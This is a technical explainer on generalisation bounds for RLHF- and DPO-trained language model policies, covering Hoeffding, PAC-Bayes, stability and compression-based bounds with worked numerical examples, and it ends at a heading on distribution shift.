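# Generalisation bounds for preference-trained policies on new, rare and severe prompts

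## What does a generalisation guarantee for a preference-trained policy say?

A generalisation guarantee is a mathematical statement about how a trained system performs on cases outside the sample that its developers trained or tested it on. For a language model, the cases are prompts, which can be any text that a user enters, and the outputs are responses. The model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and draws one of them. Researchers call this assignment of probabilities a policy and write π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. A typical guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the average loss over all prompts from some source is within 0.04 of the average loss on the sampled prompts. To interpret it, readers need to know how the developers trained the policy, what they sampled, and which loss they averaged.

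### Training on preference comparisons

The usual training data are preference comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt x with two responses and marks one of them, $y_w$, as better than the other, $y_l$. Most methods connect these labels to a notion of quality through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a score r(x, y), its reward, and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

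$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by one point is preferred 73% of the time. This is a strong assumption. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, note that if annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Real annotators may well prefer A to C at a different rate.

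Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi$ to N comparisons by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

They then train the policy to score well under that reward model while staying near a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before preference training:

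$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here ρ is the probability distribution over prompts. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives; β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the main reason for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses that annotators compared.

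The same paper shows how to skip the reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley–Terry probability becomes a function of the policy itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits that function to the labels:

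$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(\beta h_i), \qquad h_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}$$

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward of a response, and βh is the implicit reward margin between two of them.

DPO behaves badly when the labels are unanimous. If every label favours the same response, the loss keeps falling as h grows, and the policy ends by giving the other response probability zero however large β is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe this failure and propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which pulls h towards a finite target with a squared loss:

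$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big(h_i - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Suppose there are two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, every label prefers the same response, and β = 1. DPO then drives the preferred response's probability to 1, while IPO raises it only to σ(0.5), about 0.62.

### The gap between a sample and the population

Give every response a loss ℓ(x, y) between 0 for a faultless response and 1 for the worst possible one. Where a paper works with rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is one minus the reward. The population loss of a policy is its mean loss over all prompts from ρ and all its own responses to them. Developers cannot observe it. They can compute the empirical loss, on n sampled prompts with K responses drawn for each:

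$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ell(x,y)\big], \qquad \hat L(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell(x_i,y_{ij})$$

The difference between the two is the generalisation gap.

For a single policy, fixed before anyone draws the prompts, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap in a few lines. Let $Z_i$ be the average loss on the i-th prompt, a number between 0 and 1 with mean L. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality applied to an exponential gives

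$$P(L - \hat L \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(L - Z_i)}\big] \;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon + ns^2/8}$$

The product is legitimate because the prompts are independent. The second step uses a lemma of Hoeffding's: a variable with mean zero and a range of length 1 has an exponential moment of at most $e^{s^2/8}$. Choosing s = 4ε makes the right-hand side as small as possible, $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. An error in the other direction has the same bound, so the two together have probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε yields, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the prompts,

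$$|L(\pi) - \hat L(\pi)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is √(3.69/2,000), or about 0.043. If the measured loss is 0.10, the population loss is between 0.057 and 0.143, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use the same inequality for the prompt-sampling part of their bound, and their expression reduces to this one when the KL penalty is set to zero.

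The argument no longer holds if someone used the same prompts to choose the policy. The $Z_i$ are not independent draws with mean L, because the choice favoured policies that happened to do well on those prompts. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 policies on the 1,000 prompts, and each policy fails on any given prompt with probability one half, independently of the rest. Every policy has a population loss of 0.5, but the lowest measured loss will typically be near 0.45, which is outside the margin of 0.043. Training searches over far more than 1,000 policies. A policy could even memorise good responses to the n training prompts and fail on everything else, giving it an empirical loss of 0 and a population loss near 1.

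One fix is to require the inequality to hold for all M candidates at once, which replaces δ with δ/M. For a million candidates and 1,000 prompts, the margin grows from 0.043 to about 0.094. This works for a finite list fixed in advance, but a neural network has no short list of possible parameter settings. The 2026 bounds for RLHF therefore use other tools, such as the PAC-Bayes method of Tang and colleagues, which gives a looser bound the further the trained policy is from a prior chosen before seeing the data.

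Even a valid bound of this kind limits only the average loss. One policy with a population loss of 0.02 might have a slight flaw in every response, while another with the same loss might fail completely on one prompt in fifty. CVaR, the mean loss over the worst fraction of cases, and entropic risk, an average that gives exponentially more weight to large losses, can distinguish these two policies.

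### What the sample consists of

Four different things are random in preference training and testing, and more data on one of them does little for the others.

The Hoeffding margin depends on the number of prompts, n, and not on the number of responses per prompt, K, because the average of K losses on one prompt is still a single number between 0 and 1. Drawing more responses per prompt reduces the noise within each prompt, but it cannot show how the policy does on prompts outside the sample. Tang and colleagues point out that even knowing the exact mean loss on every sampled prompt would not compensate for having too few prompts.

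The responses in a test usually come from the policy being tested, while those in a preference dataset often come from an older model or a mixture of models. Zhang and Ranganath describe a comparison as four successive draws: a prompt, a response from one generator, a response from a second generator (possibly the same one), and a label. The developer chooses the distributions for the first three draws, but the label depends on the judge.

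The number of comparisons, N, can exceed the number of prompts, n, because several comparisons can share a prompt. A dataset with ten comparisons on each of 1,000 prompts has N = 10,000 but n = 1,000, so a bound that assumes N independent draws does not apply to it without modification.

The preference data also depends on which annotators are asked. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as an average over the people whom a developer might ask. If 80% of them prefer one response, three annotators picked at random will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The dataset then records a unanimous preference, which is the case in which DPO overshoots. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) model label noise either as flips at a fixed rate, as from carelessness, or as labels that become closer to random when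 the responses are of similar quality. Annotators can also disagree because their preferences differ. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) observe in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that a response which part of the population strongly prefers and another part strongly rejects can have the same average as a broadly acceptable one. Their framework lets a developer weight bad outcomes separately over prompts, responses, groups such as annotators, and the opposing policy's responses.

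A confidence level of 1 − δ is a probability over particular random draws. A bound that holds with 95% probability over new responses to fixed prompts gives no guarantee for new prompts.

### Four quantities that papers bound

Papers on preference training also differ in the quantity on the left-hand side of the inequality.

Some guarantees bound accuracy in ranking pairs of responses. Im and Li bound the mean of a loss that is 1 when the implicit reward margin βh on a new comparison is zero or negative, and 0 otherwise. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prefer to test whether π itself gives the better response at least as much probability as the worse one, since users receive samples from π. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the reference policy gives the worse response $e^{10}$ times the probability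 of the better one, an easy ratio to reach when the responses are long, and let β = 0.1. The DPO loss on this pair starts at log 2 ≈ 0.69, and any reduction makes the implicit reward rank the pair correctly. By a theorem of Chen and colleagues, π passes their test only once the loss falls to 0.31.

Some bounds use finer measures of error on pairs than ranking accuracy. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) bounds the logistic loss on new comparisons, with separate terms for the limits of the network, structure in the preferences that score differences cannot capture, and the finite sample. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) bounds the squared error in estimated reward differences. This bound falls as 1/N but grows with the number of possible prompts and the square of the number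 of possible responses, which makes it vacuous for open-ended text. It also weights errors by how often the data-collecting policy produced each response, so a large error on a response that this policy rarely gave contributes little.

Other papers bound expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's outputs and equals one minus the loss L above. Tang and colleagues bound it with the KL penalty included.

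A third group bounds the trained policy's distance from an optimal policy, often as a KL divergence. The optimal policy may be the solution π* of the RLHF objective or, in the work of Horwitz and colleagues, the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the annotators' preference.

Win rate is the probability that an annotator prefers the policy's response to a fixed opponent's, averaged over prompts and both policies' responses. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, up to an increasing rescaling of the preference probabilities, win rate is the only evaluation consistent with both the preference labels and the frequency with which prompts and responses occur. Average reward is a rescaled win rate if the Bradley–Terry model holds, but may not be otherwise.

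A small example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose every prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with losses of 0, 0.5 and 1. Annotators always choose the response with the lower loss, and a tie counts as half a win. The dataset compares only A with B. The optimum below is for the RLHF objective with β = 0.5 and a reward of one minus the loss.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Ranks A above B | Expected loss | Win rate against reference | KL divergence from optimum |
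|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | tie | 0.33 | 50% | 0.19 |
| Trained | 0.09, 0.01, 0.90 | yes | 0.91 | 12% | 3.14 |
| Optimum | 0.72, 0.26, 0.02 | yes | 0.15 | 64% | 0 |

The trained policy ranks every comparison in the dataset correctly, by its implicit reward and by its own probabilities, yet gives the worst response nine times in ten. DPO's loss doesn't reflect this because it depends on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so a policy that gave A 0.9, B 0.1 and C nothing would have the same loss. The danger also exists outside toy examples. Chen and colleagues cite several reports that DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, which must raise the probability of other responses. In their own DPO runs on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model stayed near the reference policy. When it moved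 further away, accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. This result comes from one model, with GPT-4 as the judge, so it is unclear how far larger models could move from the reference policy before their win rate fell.

A policy can also win most comparisons against a reference policy and still have a higher expected loss. Suppose the reference policy has a loss of 0.10 on every prompt, and a new policy has a loss of 0.05 on 90% of prompts and 1 on the rest. The new policy wins 90% of comparisons, but its expected loss is higher, at 0.145.

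If a policy's KL divergence from the optimum is d, Pinsker's inequality implies that its expected loss differs from the optimum's by at most √(d/2). The converse fails, because a policy can match the optimum's expected loss and still diverge from it. For example, if two responses are equally good and the optimum gives each with probability one half, a policy that always gives the first has the same expected loss but a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. When the KL penalty is added to the reward, a bound on either the reward shortfall or the divergence gives a bound on the other. This is because a derivation in the appendix of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues implies that the shortfall in penalised reward equals β times the divergence from the optimum.

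## How well do results on sampled prompts predict results on new ones?

Results on sampled prompts closely predict results on new ones if both sets come from the same distribution and nobody used the sampled prompts to train or choose the policy. Preference training complicates this because developers usually score responses with a learned reward model, which makes its own errors. They may also want to predict a policy's performance on new prompts from its results on its training prompts. Bounds for that case need strong assumptions about the data or a very compact policy, and several are vacuous at realistic sample sizes.

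### Three sources of error in RLHF

Tang and colleagues bound the whole objective that RLHF optimises, including the KL penalty. For a prompt x and response y, let w(x, y) = log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). The mean of w over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence. The quantity of interest is the population mean of ℓ + βw, where ℓ is the true loss. Developers instead average over n prompts with K responses each, replace ℓ with the reward model's estimate of the loss, and clip w to between −τ and τ.

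They clip because log ratios add up over the tokens of a response. If the policy gives each of 300 tokens a probability 10% higher than the reference policy does, w is 300 × log 1.1, or about 28.6. Without clipping, a few responses like this could dominate the average.

Tang and colleagues change one ingredient at a time, from the computed average to the population quantity, and add up the changes. For a policy fixed in advance, the gap is at most

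$$\underbrace{(1+2\beta\tau)\Big(u+\frac{u}{\sqrt K}\Big)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(|w|-\tau)_+\big]}_{\text{KL clipping error}} + \underbrace{C(\pi)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(r_\phi-r^*)^2\big]}}_{\text{reward shift error}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here $u=\sqrt{\log(4/\delta)/(2n)}$, r* is the true reward, $(z)_+$ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and C(π) is a coverage coefficient explained below.

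The factor 1 + 2βτ in the sampling error is the range of a single response's contribution, because the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the penalty between −βτ and βτ. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to this range. The term u comes from sampling prompts, and u/√K from sampling responses to those prompts.

With n = 1,000 prompts, K = 4 responses per prompt, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, u is 0.047, u/√K is 0.023 and the factor is 2, so the sampling error is about 0.14. Drawing more responses per prompt shrinks only u/√K, so even unlimited responses would leave an error of 0.094. Spreading the same 4,000 responses over 4,000 prompts, one for each, gives the same error.

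The two-stage argument separates prompts from responses, but its bound is somewhat looser than necessary. Applying Hoeffding's inequality once, to the n per-prompt averages, gives a margin of 0.086 for any K, twice the earlier margin of 0.043.

The KL clipping error doesn't shrink with more data, because clipping changes the quantity that developers measure. If every response had a log ratio of 28.6, clipping at τ = 10 would cause an error of 0.05 × 18.6 = 0.93. Raising τ to 30 would remove that error but double the sampling error to 0.28. Tang and colleagues find the threshold that minimises the sum. A small increase in τ raises the bound by 2βα per unit, where α = u + u/√K, and lowers it by β times the fraction of responses still clipped. The sum is smallest when that fraction equals 2α, whatever the value of β. In the example, the best threshold clips 14% of responses, and with 100,000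 prompts it would clip 1.4%. The theorem assumes a τ fixed in advance, so choosing it from the evaluation sample is only a heuristic, as the paper acknowledges. Developers who only want the expected loss can leave the penalty out of the evaluation, which removes the clipping error and reduces the factor 1 + 2βτ to 1.

The reward shift error is the mean error of the reward model on the policy's own responses. Tang and colleagues bound it by the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by C(π), the root-mean-square density ratio between the policy's output and that training distribution. C(π) is 1 if the two distributions are the same. One part of C(π) reflects a change in prompts, which the next section covers, and the other reflects a change in responses, which matters even when the prompts stay the same. Suppose the policy always gives a response that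 the reward model's training data contained 1% of the time. C(π) is then 1/√0.01 = 10, so a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on the training distribution allows a mean error of up to 0.5 on the policy's responses. The bound can be much larger for long responses, since any one of them usually has a tiny probability.

This part of the bound is also the hardest to evaluate, because the root-mean-square error compares the learned reward with the true one, which developers can't observe directly from pairwise labels. The paper also doesn't derive a rate at which this error falls with N, the number of preference comparisons. The n in the theorem counts evaluation prompts, so the result describes how accurately developers can measure a policy, not how good a policy they would get from a given amount of preference data.

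### Reusing the prompts to choose a policy

For a policy chosen with the help of the same prompts, Tang and colleagues give a PAC-Bayes version of the bound. Before seeing the prompts, the developer fixes a probability distribution P over possible parameter settings, the prior. After seeing them, the developer may pick any other distribution Q, the posterior, and deploy a policy with parameters drawn from Q. The bound then holds for the average over Q, with the log(4/δ) inside u replaced by

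$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(8/\delta)$$

This KL divergence compares distributions over parameters and is separate from the penalty on the policy's responses. It measures how much the prompts influenced the choice of parameters. It appears only in the sampling error, and the other two errors become averages over Q.

The simplest case is choosing among M saved checkpoints. If the prior gives each checkpoint a probability of 1/M and the posterior puts all its probability on the chosen one, the divergence is log M. In the example above, choosing the best of 20 checkpoints raises the sampling error from 0.14 to 0.19, and choosing the best of 1,000 raises it to 0.23. The increase is modest because it grows with the square root of log M. However, the list of checkpoints must not depend on the evaluation prompts. If a developer looks at the results, trains further and tests again on the same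 prompts, the new checkpoint was not on the original list, so log M no longer accounts for the added error.

Training itself searches a continuous space, where the divergence between the posterior Q and the prior can be very large. Tang and colleagues treat the last phase of stochastic gradient descent as random motion around an optimum, which makes Q Gaussian, and compare it with a Gaussian prior. Suppose Q has the same centre as the prior and half its standard deviation in every direction. The divergence is then about 0.32 per parameter, or 320 million for a model with a billion parameters, and the prompt term u falls below 1 only with more than about 160 million prompts. Training is meant to move the centre away from the prior's, which increases the divergence further. A better prior could reduce it, but the developer has to fix that prior without seeing the prompts.

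Keeping the evaluation prompts out of training avoids the problem. The policy then does not depend on those prompts, so the simpler bound applies however large the model is.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and responses

Developers with a limited budget have to choose between more prompts and more responses per prompt. If only responses cost anything, and each costs the same, Tang and colleagues' bound is smallest at K = 1. In practice there is also a cost for each new prompt. The model has to process it once, and can then reuse that computation for further responses. If this costs $c_p$ and each response costs $c_r$, the bound is smallest near

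$$K = \max\big\{1,\ (c_p/c_r)^{2/3}\big\}$$

If processing a prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, the rule gives four responses per prompt. For a short question with a long answer, processing the prompt takes less compute than generating the response, so the rule again gives one response per prompt.

This rule inherits the looseness of the two-stage argument, since the single application of Hoeffding's inequality gives no reason to draw a second response at any price. The paper's refinement, which uses variances instead of ranges, has a firmer basis. Let $\sigma_p^2$ be the variance of the mean contribution from one prompt to another, and $\sigma_r^2$ the average variance among responses to the same prompt. The variance of the measured average is $\sigma_p^2/n + \sigma_r^2/(nK)$, and minimising it for a fixed budget gives

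$$K \approx \max\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_p^2}}\right\}$$

With the same cost ratio of eight, and half as much variance within prompts as between them, this rule gives two responses per prompt. If the policy always fails or always succeeds on each prompt, there is no variance within prompts and one response is enough. Both rules are designed for the mean loss and can fail for the worst prompts, which a single response may not identify.

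### Training on a finite set of prompts

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) bound how far a policy trained on n prompts falls short of the best possible one, measured by reward minus the KL penalty.

The analysis uses a much simpler setting, in which the true reward of every response is available during training, so there are no comparisons and no reward model. The reward is also linear, meaning it is a weighted sum of d fixed features of the prompt and response. The policies considered multiply the reference policy's probabilities by the exponential of such a weighted sum. The optimal RLHF policy has this form, so it is always among them.

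The method is algorithmic stability, which compares the trained policy with one trained after replacing one of the n training prompts. If the objective differs by at most a small amount s on any prompt, the policy can't depend much on any single training prompt, so its training results must be close to its population results. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most about s × log n × log(1/δ), plus a term that falls as 1/√n.

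Li and colleagues first consider features that vary in every direction across the population. Given enough prompts, training then recovers the true weights exactly. With 4,096 features, and feature vectors and a true weight vector no longer than 1, their formula for the required number gives at least 200 trillion prompts, far more than is feasible for a language model.

Feature coverage is a weaker condition. It requires the feature vector of every possible prompt and response to be a combination of directions in which the training features already vary, plus a remainder that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of training samples. Under this condition, the generalisation gap and the shortfall from the optimum both fall as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and the rate does not depend on the number of features.

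Feature coverage is a demanding assumption for rare prompts because it must hold for every prompt, not just typical ones. If one prompt in 10,000 has a feature that no other prompt has, a sample of 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. When it does, the remainder for that prompt is as large as the feature itself, and the theorem no longer applies.

The constants are also large. With feature and weight vectors no longer than 1, the most favourable feature variances and δ = 0.05, the bound on the generalisation gap at n = 1,000 is about 21. The paper's limits on the objective already keep the gap to at most 18 in that case, so the bound is vacuous. The theorem still gives a rate under its stated conditions.

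Li and colleagues extend the result to policies that gradient methods find in T steps. The extra error falls as $T^{-1/4}$ for full gradients and $T^{-1/8}$ for stochastic ones. Matching the 1/√n rate therefore takes n² steps with full gradients and n⁴ with stochastic ones, or a million and a trillion steps for 1,000 prompts. Longer training makes the policy more stable in this model, because two policies whose gradients are both close to zero must perform almost equally well. Standard results for non-convex problems suggest the reverse. Simulations with 24 and 32 features agreed with the 1/√n rate, but they did not involve a language model.

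### Ranking new comparisons after DPO

DPO learns directly from comparisons, so its bounds can involve N. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, bound the probability that the trained model's implicit reward ranks a new comparison wrongly. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*

They follow the implicit reward margin of each comparison as training proceeds. For the main theorem, responses are single tokens, such as yes or no. The network's internal representation of a prompt, a vector g(x), stays fixed, and training changes only the final layer that turns this vector into token probabilities. The margin $r_j$ of comparison j then changes at the rate

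$$\frac{dr_j}{dt} = \frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-r_i)\,\big[(y_{w,j}-y_{l,j})^\top(y_{w,i}-y_{l,i})\big]\,\big[g(x_j)^\top g(x_i)\big]$$

where the learning rate sets the unit of time and each y is a vector with a 1 in the position of its token and 0 elsewhere. The factor $\sigma(-r_i)$ starts at one half and falls as the model learns comparison i. The first bracket is 2 if the two comparisons have the same preferred and rejected tokens, −2 if these are reversed, and 0 if they have no tokens in common. The second bracket measures how similar the two prompts' representations are.

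A new comparison follows the same equation but adds nothing to the sum. Training therefore helps with a new prompt only to the extent that the training set contains similar prompts with compatible labels. If no training prompt resembles the new prompt, the new prompt's margin stays near zero.

To get a bound from this equation, Im and Li make assumptions about how prompts cluster. Each of G concepts, such as risk aversion, has one cluster of prompts that express it and another of prompts that express its opposite. Each cluster is a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation v in every direction. Its centre is a vector b common to all prompts, plus or minus the concept's unit vector. The concept vectors are at right angles to each other and to b. All prompts in a cluster have the same preferred and rejected tokens, and the training set contains Q prompts from each cluster, so N = 2GQ.

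The bound applies after a finite amount of training, in the idealised limit of very small gradient steps. At that point every training margin is between 0.027 and 1.10, which means that the DPO loss on each comparison has fallen from 0.69 to somewhere between 0.68 and 0.29. The time needed is proportional to the number of concepts. With a probability that approaches 1 as Q grows, the ranking error on new comparisons is then at most

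$$2GQ^2 e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

This expression is vacuous for any realistic dataset. With one concept and 1,000 prompts per cluster, it equals about 780,000, but an error probability can't exceed 1. It falls below 1 only when Q exceeds about 5.6 billion. These figures apply only to the simplified statement, and the paper's appendix has a tighter version.

The theorem also requires v to be at most 1/(4√Q), which limits how large Q can be for any particular population. If v is 0.01, the theorem covers at most 625 prompts per cluster. As the developer added data, the theorem would stop applying before the simplified bound became informative.

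Im and Li check their assumptions on a dataset from Anthropic in which each persona has 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. The prompts ask the model whether it would say a given statement. In the representations of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, statements from different personas were highly similar on average. Subtracting the common component, b, reduced the similarity to nearly zero, which supports the right-angle assumption. But the high initial similarity is a problem for the theorem's requirement that b be at most half as long as a concept vector, which would keep the cosine similarity between clusters of different concepts at or below 0.2.

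They also fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-2 on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 personas. Margins grew faster with fewer personas, on both training and test statements, as the theory predicts. This supports the account of how comparisons influence each other but doesn't test the value of the error bound. For longer responses, the paper derives a similar equation with extra terms but gives no guarantee.

### Wrong labels

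The theorem above assumes that every label is correct. In their later paper on noisy feedback, Im and Li allow each label to be flipped with probability η, and cover IPO and a hinge-loss method called SLiC as well as DPO. There is now only one concept, with two clusters of prompts whose representations all have the same length. They therefore lie on a sphere, concentrated around two directions. Let ν measure the concentration and d the dimension of the representation. If the two directions are far enough apart, then early in training and with probability close to 1, the ranking error is at most

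$$c\,\exp\left(-\frac{d\,\nu^2}{5(2+\nu)}\right)$$

for some constant c, as long as η is below one half by a margin of order $\frac{2+\nu}{\nu}\sqrt{\log N/N}$.

The number of comparisons, N, does not appear in the error bound. A larger N lets the theorem tolerate more noise, while the concentration of the prompts determines how small the error is. With d = 4,096, as in the Llama models the paper uses, the exponential is about 0.02 at ν = 0.1 and below $10^{-100}$ at ν = 1. According to Im and Li, N must grow at least as fast as 1/(ν²(1 − 2η)²), ignoring logarithms. A dataset with 25% wrong labels therefore needs about four times as many comparisons as a clean one, and one with 40% wrong labels needs about 25 times as many. A 25% error rate is realistic, since the paper cites estimates of more than 25% noise in HH-RLHF, a popular preference dataset.

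The experiments show the same pattern. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on two behaviours from the Anthropic data at noise rates from 0 to 0.5, with ten runs per setting. For willingness to make acausal trades, positive and negative statements were well separated in the model's representations, with a distance of 18.3 between their averages. For desire to remove safety precautions, the distance was 5.1. Accuracy on the first behaviour held up to higher noise rates, while accuracy on the second soon began to fall almost linearly towards chance as noise increased.

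Separation depends on the model as well as the data. On the safety behaviour, the distance was 3.3 for Llama-3.2-3B and 7.2 for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.2-3B was the least robust to noise, and the instruction-tuned model was the most robust. A noise rate that does little harm with one base model may therefore be damaging with another, even on identical comparisons.

### A non-vacuous bound for a large model

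Generalisation bounds for large models can be non-vacuous if the change made by training takes very few bits to describe. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives such bounds for a model with 4 billion parameters. Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks the response, for example by running unit tests on generated code.

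The idea extends the M-candidate argument. Instead of giving every candidate policy an equal share of the failure probability δ, the proof gives larger shares to policies with shorter descriptions. A policy described in b bits gets a share of roughly $2^{-b}$, and the shares add up to at most 1 however many policies there are. The decoding scheme must be fixed in advance, but developers can find the policy in any way they like. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy then satisfies

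$$L(\pi) \le \hat L(\pi) + \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\right)\sqrt{\frac{b\log 2 + 2\log b + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where n now counts training prompts. This has the same structure as the bound of Tang and colleagues, with one term for prompts and a smaller one for responses. The description length plays the role of the divergence between posterior and prior.

One technical obstacle is that the distribution of responses changes with the policy, so a single sample of responses can't be used for all policies at once. Zhu and colleagues write each token choice as a fixed calculation on the model's outputs and random noise. They add an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each possible token's score and pick the token with the highest total, which gives each token the same probability as ordinary sampling. The noise has the same distribution for every policy, so they can treat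 it as part of the data.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes too many numbers for such a bound to be useful. Zhu and colleagues therefore first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher with a standard low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen base model, Qwen3.5-4B. They then trained a much smaller student to imitate the teacher's token probabilities on text the student generated. The student's adapter had 3,984 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The student's complete description took less than a kilobyte because the base model and the rest of the adapter's structure were fixed in advance.

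The table gives the description lengths and the resulting margins at 95% confidence. The margins follow from the paper's formula with K = 64 and include an extra 0.022 because accuracy was measured on 4,096 randomly chosen training prompts instead of all of them.

| Task | Training prompts | Description length (bits) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.109 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.077 |
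| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.083 |
| Text to database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.060 |

The guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's measured accuracy in all four domains, by 9 to 51 percentage points. Obtaining these guarantees meant losing some accuracy, as the students kept between 84% and 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training the tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning, without the imitation step, lowered the guarantees by 15% on average. A standard adapter on the same base model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding.

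A held-out test would still give a more precise estimate. With 4,096 prompts kept out of training, Hoeffding's margin is 0.021, and it applies to the more accurate teacher without compression. The compression bound is more informative about training, because it shows from the training data alone that the student learned something that carries over to new prompts. It also assumes that the training prompts are independent draws from the deployment distribution, which is questionable for merged and partly synthetic datasets. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has shown that models hundreds of times larger can be compressed this far without losing reward.

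### What preference rewards would require

The theorem needs a reward function that is fixed before anyone draws the prompts and that can score any response. A frozen reward model with outputs between 0 and 1 qualifies if its developers trained it on other prompts. The theorem would then bound the loss as estimated by the reward model. The reward shift error would still have to be added, because compressing the policy does not make the reward model more accurate. The KL penalty is less of an obstacle, because developers could train with the penalty and bound the loss without it.

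Developers could avoid relying on a reward model by bounding the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent. The choice of annotator and the opponent's response would then be two more sources of randomness that don't depend on the policy. Zhu and colleagues already allow for such noise in their extension to tasks where the model interacts with a random environment. But their evaluation used 64 responses to each of 4,096 prompts, which would require 262,144 human comparisons. Using one response per prompt would reduce this to 4,096, but the margin for a policy like the mathematics student would rise from 0.109 to 0.176.

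Smaller datasets would weaken the guarantee further. If the mathematics experiment had used 50,000 training prompts instead of 456,285, with everything else unchanged, the margin would have been 0.28.

Ranking error would be easier to bound, because checking whether a policy's implicit reward ranks a comparison correctly doesn't require sampling responses. The same argument therefore works without the Gumbel noise or the factor 1 + 1/√K. For a policy with a 7,726-bit description, 100,000 independent comparisons would give a margin of about 0.16. Such a bound could be non-vacuous without any assumption about clusters, but it wouldn't measure how good the policy's own responses are.

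These calculations all assume that a model can learn what annotators prefer by adjusting only a few thousand low-precision numbers. Zhu and colleagues tested only tasks with checkable answers, where the base model may already have most of the skills it needs. Preferences about tone, honesty or when to refuse might need a longer description. At 50,000 prompts, a description four times as long would raise the margin from 0.28 to about 0.54.

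## What can be promised when the prompt distribution changes?

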